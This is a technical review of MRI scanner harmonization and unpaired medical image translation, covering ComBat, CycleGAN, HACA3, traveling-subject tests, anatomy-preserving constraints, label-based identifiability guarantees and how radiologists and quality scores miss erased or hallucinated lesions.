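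In the example above, ComBat without the diagnosis in $X_{ij}$ would add about 0.5 cm³ to site A's measurements relative to site B's. With the diagnosis, it would add about 0.2 cm³. Studies of Alzheimer's disease often include the diagnosis for this reason. *Multimodal network alterations in diagnosis-age-defined early- and late-onset Alzheimer's disease*, for example, includes diagnostic group, age and sex. This works for comparing groups of patients, but not for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

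ComBat produces no image, so it can't draw a false lesion, but it also gives a radiologist nothing to read. It needs enough scans from each scanner to estimate the site terms, so it can't correct a scan from a new site. Its linear model may miss site effects that vary across the brain.

### Four ways to translate the images

The earliest unpaired methods trained one CycleGAN for each pair of sites. Harmonizing 11 scanners to a common reference this way takes ten separate models, and none of them learns from the others' data. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (Scholz, Erdur and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a successful change of style can be. In its experiment, a CycleGAN trained on two London scanners converted scans to the style of one of them, and a scanner classifier then labelled every converted scan as coming from the intended scanner.

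The same CycleGAN ruined age prediction. Scholz and colleagues trained a program to predict age from scans from the two scanners and tested it on scans from a third. Its $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average age every time, was 0.58 on the unharmonized scans and −6.53 after CycleGAN. CycleGAN had not been trained on scans from the third scanner, which probably explains part of the drop. Still, it would have passed a check that measured only whether the site difference had gone.

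IGUANe, a method by Roca and colleagues, trains one generator to translate scans from ten source scanners into the style of an eleventh. Training also uses ten generators that translate in the opposite direction and 20 discriminators, but a user needs only the forward generator, which can also process scans from unfamiliar sites.

Its most important feature is that it draws training scans from each source scanner so that the ages match those at the reference scanner. The average age at the source scanners ranged from 25 to 72, compared with 45 at the reference scanner. Without this correction, the discriminator would reward the network for making old brains look younger. Versions without this sampling and the separate discriminators for each scanner preserved the signs of ageing less well.

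Roca and colleagues trained IGUANe only on healthy people, which prevents it from mistaking a disease for a site effect. However, like Kim and colleagues' diffusion model, it never learns what a lesion looks like. IGUANe's small corrections make it less likely to erase a tumour outright, but Roca and colleagues leave brain lesions to future work.

CALAMITI and HACA3 learn to separate anatomy from contrast by training on the different MRI sequences that patients often have in one session, for example a T1 and a T2 scan. One part of the network extracts an anatomy map, another summarizes the contrast, and a decoder combines the anatomy from one scan with the contrast of the other. To harmonize a new scan, the decoder combines the new scan's anatomy with the contrast of a scan from the target site.

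CALAMITI assumes that both sequences show the same anatomy. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *HACA3* that this is not quite true, because FLAIR shows the edges of white-matter lesions more clearly than T1. HACA3 therefore requires only that the anatomy maps of one patient resemble each other more than they resemble maps of other places or the original images. It reduces the contrast to two numbers, so little of the target patient's anatomy can leak into the result.

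This design also reduces the effect of prevalence mismatch. The paired sequences come from the same patient, so a tumour in one is normally present in the other, and HACA3 has no discriminator that compares one site's collection with another's. But if the anatomy map misses a faint lesion, the decoder has no information from which to reconstruct it.

A normalizing flow is a chain of reversible steps that turns images into random numbers with a bell-curve distribution, so it can be used to calculate how probable any image is. Harmonizing Flows, a method described by Yang and colleagues, trains a flow on scans from one reference site, then trains a second network to undo artificial changes to the appearance of those scans. For a new site, the method adjusts this second network until its outputs have a high probability under the flow. *BlindHarmony* (2023) likewise needs only the target site's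 scans for training. In its comparison, CycleGAN distorted structures, while the flow method came closer to the real target scans.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the reversible steps may help preserve fine anatomical detail. But in Harmonizing Flows, only the flow is reversible, and the second network changes the scan. Rating outputs by their probability at the reference site is also risky, because scans showing a disease that is rare there are less probable.

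### One man on 116 scanners

Traveling subjects, people scanned at more than one site, provide the most direct test of harmonization. Their anatomy barely changes between visits, so differences between their scans come almost entirely from the equipment. Zuo and colleagues used 12 people who had scans at two sites. CycleGAN and a related method, CUT, produced convincing images that were hardly closer to the real target scans than the unharmonized ones, probably because the methods had shifted the anatomy slightly. A third method, HACA3, scored higher than both.

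Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, published the largest test of this kind in April 2026. Their model, HACA3+, keeps HACA3's basic design but learned from 996 people on 132 scanners, compared with 21 scanners for HACA3. It also copes better with scans that cut off part of the head. Hays and colleagues tested both versions on three groups:

- 14 people, five healthy and nine with stable multiple sclerosis, whose scans came from nine sites over three months. Each person visited only some of the sites.
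- One healthy man, on 116 scanners.
- Five adults from a public dataset called MASiVar, each on three or four scanners at three institutions.

In the first group, HACA3 and HACA3+ matched the real target scans about equally well. For the other two, the researchers measured how much each brain region's volume varied between scanners, as a percentage of its average.

| Region | 116 scanners: original | HACA3 | HACA3+ | MASiVar: original | HACA3 | HACA3+ |
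|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral grey matter | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Cerebral white matter | 6.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Ventricles | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Thalamus | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Harmonization cut the variation by more than half in most of these comparisons. HACA3+ was not significantly better than HACA3 in either group, and with only five people, none of the MASiVar results reached statistical significance. In a separate test of 20 traveling subjects, on scanners not used to train either model, HACA3+ matched the target scans better than HACA3 did, which Hays and colleagues attribute mainly to its larger training set. They note that they validated the models mainly in healthy people and people with multiple sclerosis, and that nobody has tested them in other populations.

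### What a traveling subject can't show

A method could reduce variation between scanners to zero by giving everyone the same average brain, so low variation does not prove that the harmonized brain is the right one. Roca and colleagues therefore checked whether people who differed before harmonization still differed afterwards. IGUANe preserved these differences much better than four other methods, although it barely changed the similarity between scans of the same person. Roca and colleagues suspect that some of the other methods improved this similarity partly by making different people's scans look alike.

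The larger gap is in which people are scanned on more than one scanner. The seven public datasets of these people that Yang and colleagues list contain 64 people in total, and none of those with a reported age was over 55. A network that removes every tumour could still get an excellent score on scans of healthy 30-year-olds, because they have no tumours to remove.

Results from nine patients with multiple sclerosis are better evidence, but only for that disease and for common errors. If a method erased a lesion in one patient in ten, there would be a 39% chance that none of the nine was affected. An error in a single small lesion could also fail to show up in scores averaged over the whole head.

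How easily researchers could fill the gap by scanning the same patients on different scanners depends on the disease. Atrophy in dementia progresses slowly, so a patient could visit two scanners in one week with almost no change. A recent stroke can look different within days, which would make it hard to separate changes in the patient from differences between scanners. Tumours grow or shrink under treatment, and seriously ill patients may not be able to make several trips. For these patients, two scans on the same day at neighbouring scanners are more realistic than visits to nine sites.

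### Do disease effects survive?

Lu and colleagues altered their volunteers' scans to imitate atrophy of the hippocampus, so they knew the correct answer when they compared three harmonization methods. ComBat detected the atrophy when the researchers had estimated its site terms from a separate training group. When ComBat estimated them from the test scans themselves, it could not distinguish scans with atrophy from those without it. The likely reason is the same as in the example with sites A and B. The researchers gave ComBat no characteristics such as diagnosis, so it may have treated part of the atrophy as a site effect. HACA3 kept most of the regions that should not have changed closest to their original volumes.

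The best evidence from real patients comes from multiple sclerosis lesions. Zuo and colleagues trained a lesion-outlining program on one site's scans, where its Dice score was 0.593. The score fell to 0.348 on another site's scans and rose to 0.590 after HACA3 harmonized them. Experts had outlined the lesions independently, so the program could not have scored this well if harmonization had removed or moved most of them. But a Dice score depends mainly on the larger lesions, so it could stay high even if some of the smallest disappeared.

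The results for Alzheimer's disease are mixed. Roca and colleagues trained classifiers to tell patients from healthy people, and harmonization with IGUANe raised their accuracy from 84.5% to 87.1%. But when they measured the hippocampus with a program that works on any MRI contrast, the difference between patients and healthy people was larger on the raw scans than after IGUANe. They conclude that harmonization may not always be necessary. For some measurements, it may be safest to skip translation and use a program that is robust to site effects.

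Cackowski, Barbier and colleagues (2021), in *ImUnity*, also report that their image-level method removed site effects while improving the classification of patients. Roca and colleagues object that this evaluation did not consider training data in which the condition was unevenly distributed, the case where harmonization is most likely to remove signs of disease.

Scholten and colleagues' sites were unbalanced in this way, and their results were less encouraging. Their study included 131 participants aged 7 to 21, 63 with prenatal alcohol exposure. HACA3 made the scans look more alike, but significant site effects remained in the same regional volumes as before. ComBat removed these effects. The exposed group had a smaller right superior frontal gyrus, a region at the front of the brain, in the original data (p = 0.034) and after ComBat (p = 0.035), but the difference was no longer significant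 after HACA3 (p = 0.17).

The estimated difference shrank by only 8%, so most of the change in the p-value must come from greater uncertainty or from the correction for testing several regions. The result therefore does not show that HACA3 erased the effect. HACA3's training data also included only adults. But a study that relied on the harmonized scans would have missed a difference that the original scans showed.

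Yang and colleagues conclude that current techniques can remove site differences, but that researchers have yet to verify that biological information survives. They describe a direct test in which researchers measure a disease effect in a balanced dataset, then select scans so that patients cluster at one site, and check whether the original effect remains after harmonization. Researchers have used this design to evaluate ComBat on measurements, but the tests of IGUANe, HACA3 and HACA3+ described here did not include it.

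## Can extra constraints or labels make the translation correct?

Extra constraints and labels can exclude many of the wrong translations that the CycleGAN objective permits. The constraints used in practice mostly compare the translated scan with the original, so they help preserve anatomy that both kinds of scan show but are much weaker for a lesion that only one kind shows. Some methods are mathematically guaranteed to exclude every wrong translation by using labels or a single matched pair of scans. These guarantees assume reliable labels and an exact correspondence between the two kinds of scan, and researchers have barely tested the methods on medical images.

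### Comparing the translation with the original

An extra loss helps only if it penalizes the wrong translation more than the correct one, and some losses don't. *Unsupervised Medical Image Translation Using Cycle-MedGAN* (Armanious, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compared each scan with its reconstruction both pixel by pixel and by the features that a separate pre-trained network extracts. On PET-to-CT translation of the head, with eight test patients, similarity to the real CT rose from 0.896 to 0.912. The gain was mainly in sharpness. But a network that reconstructs a scan exactly also reproduces its features, so every reshuffled solution with zero cycle loss also has zero feature loss. Armanious and colleagues warn that their images may omit diagnostic information and do not intend them for diagnosis.

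Structure losses compare the translated scan directly with the original. The simplest compares edges using the image gradient, which measures how sharply and in which direction brightness changes at each pixel. Hiasa, Otake and colleagues (2018) added a gradient consistency loss to make boundaries more accurate when translating pelvic MRI to CT, in *Cross-modality image synthesis from unpaired data using CycleGAN*. This loss penalises a network that shifts or flips the anatomy. It also protects patient A's inflamed patch, which has a visible border on both FLAIR and T1. However, the patch is brighter than the surrounding white matter on FLAIR and darker on T1, so the gradient at its border reverses, and an edge loss that takes direction into account would penalise the correct translation.

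The modality-independent neighbourhood descriptor (MIND) avoids this problem. It describes each pixel by how closely its surroundings resemble those of nearby pixels. *Exploring constraints on CycleGAN-based CBCT enhancement for adaptive radiotherapy* (2021) gives the descriptor of image $I$ at pixel $x$ as

$$F_x^{(\alpha)}(I) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{D(I,x,\alpha)}{V(I,x)}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a weighted average of the squared brightness differences between the area around $x$ and the same area shifted by $\alpha$. $V$ is the average of $D$ over shifts to the four neighbouring pixels, and $Z$ is a scaling constant. Shifts within a 9 by 9 square give 81 numbers per pixel, and the loss adds up how much these numbers differ between the original and the translation.

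Multiplying the brightness by $a$ and adding a constant multiplies both $D$ and $V$ by $a^2$, so the descriptor stays the same. Setting $a = -1$ inverts the contrast, which is why the descriptor can accept patient A's correct T1 scan. For the same reason, it can miss errors when translating FLAIR to FLAIR between two scanners. A lesion on an even background would have the same descriptor if its contrast were inverted, or if its contrast were a tenth of the correct value but still large compared with the image noise.

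*Unpaired Brain MR-to-CT Synthesis using a Structure-Constrained CycleGAN* (2018) reports that adding a MIND loss gave better synthetic CT than plain CycleGAN, with results similar to those of a CycleGAN trained on paired scans. The method also selected training images by their position, so the MIND loss may not account for the whole gain.

### Rotations, crops and patches

Geometry consistency, a constraint proposed by Fu and colleagues, requires that rotating or flipping a scan before translation give the same result as doing so afterwards. With quarter turns, this rules out the mirror-image brain, because mirroring an image and then turning it gives a different result from turning it and then mirroring it. It does not rule out the lesion map $x \mapsto 30 - x$, because rotation doesn't change a lesion's size.

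In *Unsupervised Joint Image Transfer and Uncertainty Quantification Using Patch Invariant Networks*, Angermann, Haltmeier and Siyal (2022) cut out a square with 70% to 100% of the scan's width, enlarge it to full size and translate it. The result should match the same crop taken from the translated whole scan.

This constraint penalises the lesion map. Enlarging a 70% crop makes an 8 mm lesion appear 11 mm wide, so the map would draw it at 19 mm. In the translated whole scan the lesion is 22 mm wide, and cropping and enlarging that scan makes it 31 mm. The two widths disagree, whereas a faithful translation gives 11 mm both ways. But the constraint does not penalise a network that erases the lesion from both the crop and the whole scan, because the two outputs agree.

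Angermann and colleagues also train the network to predict its own uncertainty from these disagreements. They report that the uncertainty map correlates with the real error, and that the method was more accurate than four others on brain MRI, knee MRI and head CT. But a consistently erased lesion would produce no disagreement, so the map could show high confidence where the lesion had been.

Contrastive unpaired translation (CUT), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the return generator. It requires each patch of the output to resemble the input patch at the same position more than it resembles other input patches. For an output patch with features $v$, matching input features $v^+$ and other input features $v_n^-$, the loss is

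$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{v \cdot v^+/\tau}}{e^{v \cdot v^+/\tau} + \sum_n e^{v \cdot v_n^-/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and there are 255 other patches. If a lesion patch has a similarity of 0.8 to its own input patch and 0.2 to the others, the loss is 0.5. If the network replaces the lesion with white matter and the similarities swap, the loss jumps to 11.5.

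CUT penalizes erasing a lesion heavily, but only in the few patches that cover it. A 15 mm lesion covers 0.3% of a 240 by 240 mm slice, so a training sample of 256 random positions has about a 45% chance of missing the lesion completely. Because CUT doesn't translate the image back, hiding information in the translated image doesn't reduce the training loss. But CUT assumes that content stays in place. On a digit-rotation task, which violates this assumption, Shrestha and colleagues measured a translation error of 0.81 for CUT and 0.60 for CycleGAN.

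### Lesions that only one scan shows

Losses that compare the translation with the original assume that what is visible in one is visible in the other. A white-matter lesion can have a clear edge on FLAIR and almost none on T1. If the correct T1 scan has no visible edge there, a structure loss still rewards the network for drawing one.

A structure loss can favour a wrong translation when the correct one contains edges that the original lacks. On a T1 scan taken after an injection of contrast agent, the actively enhancing part of a brain tumour often appears as a ring, while FLAIR may show the same area as one bright region. A network translating FLAIR to contrast-enhanced T1 would then have to add the ring, but the structure loss penalises the ring's edges, so an image without it has a lower loss than the correct image. Giving the structure loss less weight reduces this problem but also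 makes the loss less effective at preserving everything else.

*Unified MRI Brain Image Translation via Hierarchical Tumor Structure Comparison* (Cai, Wei and Zhou, 2026) makes the same objection to contrastive patches. Tumour features at the same position can differ greatly between MRI sequences, while two parts of the same tumour region tend to look alike within one sequence.

Developers can avoid the conflict by constraining only structures they know both scans should show. *Overview of image-to-image translation by use of deep neural networks* (2019) describes segmentation networks, which outline organs, as a way to constrain shape during translation. If the liver's outline changes, for example, the loss rises. This protects the shape of outlined organs, but not their interiors or any structure without an outline. In tests by Ren and colleagues, a method with a segmentation loss still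 removed a multiple sclerosis lesion.

*Path and Bone-Contour Regularized Unpaired MRI-to-CT Translation* (2025) refines this idea by training a network to infer bone contours from the MRI and requiring the synthetic CT to keep them. It also penalises the length of the path an image takes during translation, which favours small changes. Inferring the contours avoids copying every soft-tissue edge into the CT, but a network that has learned plausible contours might draw intact bone where a tumour has eroded it.

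*Curvilinear Structure-preserving Unpaired Cross-domain Medical Image Translation* (2025) presents a method for preserving blood vessels in translated images. It reports better images and vessel outlines than earlier methods on retinal photographs, X-ray images of blood vessels and angiography with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images tissue with light. Neither method is designed to preserve lesions.

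### Matched scans that do not line up

RegGAN, from *Breaking the Dilemma of Medical Image-to-image Translation* (2021), uses real scans of the same patient even when they are poorly aligned. It treats a misaligned target scan $\tilde{y}$ as a correct answer with noise in it. A second network estimates a deformation $T$ that lines the translation up with $\tilde{y}$, and the loss compares the two after the deformation:

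$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \tilde{y} - G(x) \circ T \big\rVert_1$$

RegGAN trains its generator together with a registration network, so the generator doesn't have to blur its output to allow for patients who moved between scans. The paper reports that RegGAN beat ordinary paired training on aligned scans and cycle consistency on misaligned or unpaired scans, with fewer network parameters than cycle consistency uses.

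A smooth deformation can move or resize a tumour, but it can't create one or remove it completely. RegGAN therefore penalises added and erased tumours, as other paired training does. It penalises size errors less, because the deformation can correct part of them. For example, a slight deformation can turn a 9 mm lesion back into an 8 mm one. If the two scans come from different people, comparing them no longer helps preserve the lesion, because one person may have a tumour that the other lacks, and a deformation can't correct for that.

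### Outlining the tumours

The most direct way to preserve a tumour in translation is to outline it in the training scans. Cai and colleagues did this in HTSCGAN, which generates missing MRI sequences. It trains on paired scans, so it shows what tumour labels can add in the easier setting where the correct translation is available.

The network learns to keep the features of different tumour regions distinct. A separate classifier sorts small patches into enhancing tumour, non-enhancing tumour, swelling and normal tissue, and training makes its results on the generated scan match those on the real one. A third network learns how the regions fit together by filling in masked tumour regions. HTSCGAN needs no outlines after training.

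Cai and colleagues tested it on BraTS 2020 by replacing missing sequences with generated ones and running a tumour-outlining program on the result. These are the Dice scores, averaged over all combinations of missing sequences:

| Replacement for the missing sequences | Enhancing tumour | Whole tumour | Average of three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 0.653 | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Same network without the tumour components | 0.655 | 0.822 | 0.744 |
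| MMTransformer, the best rival on average | 0.671 | 0.822 | 0.755 |
| HTSCGAN | 0.677 | 0.836 | 0.765 |

The tumour components account for most of the gain over a blank image, but that gain is only 0.024. TSF, a competing method, scored 0.636 for the enhancing tumour, so its generated images were worse than a blank one. Even with HTSCGAN, similarity to the real scan was 0.636 within the tumour area, compared with 0.845 across the whole image.

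The tumour-area comparison left out tumours that fitted in a box of 32 by 32 pixels, about 24 mm across at the images' scale, so it doesn't cover small lesions. The slices came from tumour patients, so they can't show whether the network would add false tumours to scans of healthy people.

*Bridging Day and Night* trains on unpaired street scenes with labeled objects. Its discriminator has a second output that outlines objects such as cars and traffic lights. If this output finds an object where people marked none in the original image, training treats it as a hallucination. The features at that spot are then pushed towards those of the original image and away from the average features of each type of object. Training an object detector on the translated images improved its average precision by 15.5%, and by 31.7% for traffic lights and similar classes.

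A medical version would need every lesion marked in the source scans. If a radiologist missed one, training would treat the correctly translated lesion as a hallucination and push the network to erase it.

### Matching tumour scans to tumour scans

None of the constraints so far guarantees a unique solution. Shrestha and Fu obtained a guarantee in 2024 with diversified distribution matching, which splits both collections by a label $u$ that translation should not change. The label could be the presence of a tumour or the patient's age group. A separate discriminator for each label compares only images that share it. If $\mu_u$ and $\nu_u$ are the source and target distributions for label $u$, a single reversible network $G$ must satisfy

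$$G_*\mu_u = \nu_u \quad \text{for every label } u$$

The labels are sufficiently diverse if, for any two separate regions $A$ and $B$ of the source domain, at least one label gives them different probabilities:

$$\mu_u(A) \neq \mu_u(B) \quad \text{for some } u$$

Each region must be open, connected and non-empty. By the theorem, if the labels are sufficiently diverse, any optimal $G$ equals the correct translation for almost every image.

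A wrong solution needs an automorphism that preserves the distribution of images under every label. If a continuous automorphism of this kind moved some image, it would map a small region $A$ around that image onto a separate region $B$. $A$ and $B$ would then have equal probability under every label, which the diversity condition rules out.

Suppose half the patients in each collection are younger, with lesions averaging 12 mm, and half are older, with lesions averaging 18 mm, and both groups have a standard deviation of 4 mm. Without labels, the map $x \mapsto 30 - x$ is undetectable, because the mixture is symmetric around 15 mm. With labels, the discriminator for younger patients can detect this map, because it raises their average from 12 to 18 mm. The map $x \mapsto 24 - x$ would leave the younger patients' distribution unchanged, but it would cut the older patients' average from 18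 to 6 mm, which their discriminator could detect.

No smooth, invertible map can change lesion sizes and still preserve the size distributions of both the younger and the older patients. An 8 mm lesion is about 14 times as common among the younger patients as among the older ones, and a 22 mm lesion is about 14 times as common among the older patients. A map that preserves both distributions must send each lesion to a size with the same ratio of younger to older frequency. Since this ratio falls steadily as size increases, every lesion must keep its size.

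### Which labels are enough?

Labelling scans as tumour or healthy stops a difference in tumour prevalence between the two collections from affecting tumours in the translated scans. Erasing tumours no longer helps the network match a healthier target collection, because it compares tumour scans only with other tumour scans. The labels also prevent it from swapping sick and healthy patients.

But these labels are not diverse enough to determine the tumour's size. If diameters in the tumour group are symmetric around 15 mm, the size reversal leaves their distribution unchanged, so that group's discriminator cannot detect it. The healthy group's discriminator cannot detect it either, because that group has no tumours.

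Adding age groups would fix the size in this example, but not the side of the brain. If lesions are equally common on the left and right at every age, a network could move every lesion to the opposite side undetected. Labels only fix features whose frequency differs between the labelled groups. Shrestha and Fu also show that small violations of the diversity condition do limited harm, but moving a lesion to the other side of the brain is not a small violation.

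More labels help in theory, but they leave fewer scans in each group. The two sets of scans within a group can also still differ, for example in how many tumours have dead tissue at the centre.

### A flow-matching version

In 2025, Shrestha and Fu adapted the method to flow matching, which avoids the instability of adversarial training. Simply adding labels to ordinary flow matching fails. For example, if tumour scans have to move from left to right in some abstract space while healthy scans move from right to left, their straight paths cross in the middle, where the network can give only one velocity. It learns the average of the two, so the images turn back and end up in the wrong group.

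To fix this, they first train a network to learn curved paths that keep the labelled groups apart, then train a second network to learn one flow that follows those paths. On simulated two-dimensional data, the average translation error was 2.4, compared with 10.0 for flow matching with labels and straight paths.

The gain was much smaller for translating photographs of faces into cartoons, with male and female as the labels. The content distance between the photograph and its cartoon (lower is better) was 0.59 with the new method, 0.60 with labels and straight paths, and 0.66 without labels. The older adversarial version scored 0.58, but its cartoons were less realistic as a group.

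The two-stage training assumes that the labelled groups do not overlap, which conflicts with the diversity condition. If tumour scans never occur in the healthy group, only one distribution covers the region of tumour scans, and the network can swap tumours between patients. This efficient version can keep the groups apart but can't guarantee that each patient's translation has the right content.

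### Coronary images without a correct answer

The closest medical test of diversified matching is *Translation Identifiability-Guided Unsupervised Cross-Platform Super-Resolution for OCT Images*. Song, Shrestha and colleagues translated low-resolution OCT images of human coronary arteries into the style of a sharper machine. They had 104 images from each machine, half showing a layered vessel wall and half not, and used the presence or absence of layers as the label.

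They measured the result with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images using features from a pre-trained network. Lower values mean the collections are more alike. The FID was 119 for CycleGAN, 92 for a method that also needs outlines of the vessel layers, and 84 for their method. Their method also took 44% less time per pass through the training data than the outline-based one.

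The FID result is good evidence that the labels improved the style of the images with little downside. It doesn't establish that the method found the correct translation, because FID compares only collections of images. Song and colleagues had no matching high-resolution images, so they could check the structures only by eye. With one yes-or-no label, the diversity condition is also unlikely to hold for everything an artery image can show.

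### One matched pair

Labelling every scan takes a lot of work. Shrestha and colleagues proved in 2026 that one correctly matched pair, which they call an anchor, can replace the labels if the correct translation is local enough. Their condition concerns the Jacobian $J_G(x)$, a table that records how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Among all reversible translations that match the target distribution and translate the anchor $x_0$ into its true counterpart $y_0$, their method selects the one whose table has the fewest non-zero entries:

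$$\min_G\ \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J_G(x) \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_*\mu = \nu, \quad G(x_0) = y_0$$

The correct translation must satisfy a structural sparsity condition. For every input pixel, there must be a group of output pixels that all depend on that pixel and share no other input pixel. The condition holds, for example, if each output pixel depends on the 3 by 3 square of input pixels around it, because the output pixels diagonally above left and below right of an input pixel then share only that pixel. A further technical assumption rules out degenerate data.

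The proof has three steps:

1. Under these conditions, earlier work on sparse functions implies that the selected translation can differ from the correct one only in limited ways. It may rearrange the source pixels and apply a separate reversible function to each pixel's brightness.
2. Distribution matching leaves a finite number of such errors. A smooth function that preserves the distribution of a single pixel's brightness either changes nothing or reverses the ranking from darkest to brightest. An image with four pixels has 24 arrangements and 16 combinations of reversals, so at most 384 candidates remain.
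3. The anchor eliminates the wrong candidates. If a pixel's brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, reversal turns 0.2 into 0.8 and leaves only 0.5 unchanged. A randomly chosen anchor has probability zero of agreeing with a wrong candidate at every pixel.

Redrawing a lesion at a new size changes many pixels together and makes each output pixel depend on more of the input, so the first step excludes the lesion map before the second step begins. Most of the protection for lesions therefore comes from the sparsity condition rather than the anchor.

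### From one anchor to ten

The digit experiment supports the claim that the sparsity term and the anchor are both necessary. The translation error was 0.50 with distribution matching alone, 0.63 with only the sparsity term added, 0.65 with only the anchor added, and 0.20 with both. Five runs with different anchors and shorter training had an average error of 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the choice of anchor and the length of training may both matter.

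One anchor was not enough for the harder task of turning outline drawings of shoes into photographs of the shoes rotated by 90 degrees. The table shows the perceptual distance to the correct photograph (lower is better).

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.65 |
| StarGAN-v2, without anchors | 0.39 |
| 1 anchor | 0.40 |
| 2 anchors | 0.39 |
| 5 anchors | 0.38 |
| 10 anchors | 0.32 |
| Diversified matching, with the type of shoe as the label | 0.29 |

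With a single anchor, the method did no better than an older method without anchors. Shrestha and colleagues say theory and practice differ because real images meet the sparsity condition only approximately and training does not find the exact best solution. Ten matched pairs are still far fewer than paired training normally uses, and many hospitals could collect them.

The shoe experiment also used compressed images, with a grid of 16 by 16 cells instead of the full 128 by 128 pixels. On a 240 mm brain slice, each cell would be 15 mm wide, almost twice the width of an 8 mm lesion. The only biological test used measurements of gene activity in lung cancer cells. These papers report results on patient scans for structure losses, but not for the anchor method or the flow-matching version.

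### Do the assumptions hold for patients?

The guarantees assume a reversible translation with one correct result for each scan. Translation between scanners with the same settings comes closest to meeting these assumptions, whereas an MRI does not determine the matching PET. MRI to CT may not be reversible, since soft tissues that differ on MRI may look the same on CT. According to *Topology-aware Pathological Consistency Matching for Weakly-Paired IHC Virtual Staining* (2026), the strict one-to-one correspondence behind cycle consistency often does not hold for microscope images either.

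The sparsity condition is plausible for translating between MRI sequences of the same head, where most changes are local. It is doubtful when each output pixel depends on the whole scan. This may be the case when converting MRI to Hounsfield units, because MRI brightness has no standard scale and each pixel has to be compared with the rest of the image unless software has already standardised the brightness.

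The anchor pairs must also be exact. Shrestha and colleagues do not analyse noisy or approximate pairs, yet two scans of a patient rarely align perfectly outside the skull. If one patient in ten has a tumour, ten randomly chosen anchors also have a 35% chance of including no tumours. The theorem doesn't require an anchor with a tumour, but without one, a network that meets the theorem's conditions only approximately would have no matched example of a tumour.

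Matching scans within each label group can still erase disease that the labels miss. Suppose radiologists overlooked a small tumour in 2% of the source scans labelled healthy and 0.5% of the target scans labelled healthy. By the formula for prevalence mismatch, a perfect match within the healthy group erases at least 75% of the overlooked tumours in the source scans. Training on the tumour group works against this, because the same network has to preserve the tumours there. But overlooked tumours are likely to be smaller and fainter, and the network could learn to keep the obvious ones and erase the rest.

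Labels give even less protection against changes to diseases they don't cover. If only tumours are labelled, strokes can still be more common in one set of scans than the other within each labelled group, and matching then pushes the network to erase or add strokes just as it would without labels.

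## Would a radiologist or an image-quality score notice?

No constraint or label rules out every content change, so translated scans still need checking. Radiologists often can't tell a synthetic scan from a real one, and even when they can, they may not know what the real scan would have shown. The usual image-quality scores average over a whole image or collection of images, so a missing lesion barely affects them. A real scan of the same patient in the target modality would expose many of these errors, but translation is most useful for patients who don't have one.

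### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers often call a false feature in a generated image a hallucination, but they disagree about which errors the word covers. Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the image. They call a hallucination impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task, and benign if it has no significant effect. Under this definition, both an added lesion and an erased one can be hallucinations.

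The definition leaves out obvious errors, however harmful they are. It also depends on the reader, because an error that fools a patient may be obvious to a specialist. Two studies of the same images could therefore count different numbers of hallucinations if their readers had different training. Whether a hallucination is impactful or benign can also change, for example if a doctor later uses the image for a different purpose.

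Xia and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly for nuclear medicine, because hallucinations in that field typically appear as small added abnormalities. They count realistic abnormalities or artefacts in the generated image that are inconsistent with the reference scan. They classify an erased lesion or a uniform error in brightness as a general error.

This choice can greatly change a study's results. Suppose a network erases 400 of 500 tumours to match a healthier target collection. It has produced no hallucinations under Xia and colleagues' definition, but may have produced 400 under the FDA scientists' definition. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports whether it includes missing lesions.

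Xia and colleagues review other definitions. Some include implausible, dream-like content, while others include only content that could mislead a clinician. One, written for tomographic reconstruction, also covers false structures that conventional software produces without AI.

### Why a plausible error is harder to catch

Radiologists are used to faulty images. A CT image computed from too narrow a range of angles has line artefacts, which a radiologist can see and trace to the scanner. If a smoothing filter seems to have blurred a lesion, the radiologist can turn the filter off.

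Granstedt and colleagues contrast the line artefacts with a CT image that an AI program had sharpened after its resolution was reduced fourfold. The output contained two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that were not in the patient. These false features looked like normal parts of a CT image, and the errors became evident only when the output was compared with the reference image, which conventional software had computed from the complete measurements.

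In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) added a simulated lesion to a brain MRI and reconstructed the image from reduced data to simulate scans four and eight times faster. At eightfold speed, the lesion disappeared from both the conventional and the AI reconstruction. The conventional image was visibly poor, so a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis.

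They also describe a CT study of liver metastases. Three readers gave AI images made with a reduced X-ray dose an average quality score of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for conventional images at the standard dose. But the readers found only 136 of 161 metastases on the AI images, compared with 159 on the conventional ones. The dose and the software both changed, so the study can't show which caused the drop in detection. It does show that readers can give higher quality scores to images on which they miss more metastases.

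These examples involve sharpening and reconstruction, not unpaired translation. The problem is likely to be at least as serious for CycleGAN, because its discriminator trains the generator to remove the visible flaws that would warn a radiologist.

### Telling real from synthetic

Many reader studies ask radiologists whether an image is real. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a CycleGAN-based network to turn T2 scans of patients with pituitary adenomas, tumours at the base of the brain, into three kinds of diffusion image. Diffusion images show how freely water moves through tissue and help surgeons judge how firm a tumour is. Two neuroradiologists, with 10 and 12 years of experience, each judged 25 real and 25 synthetic images of each kind.

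They recognized only 19.3% of the synthetic images and labelled about 17% of the real images as synthetic, so they answered "real" more than 80% of the time for both kinds of image. Their overall accuracy was 49% and 52%, no better than guessing.

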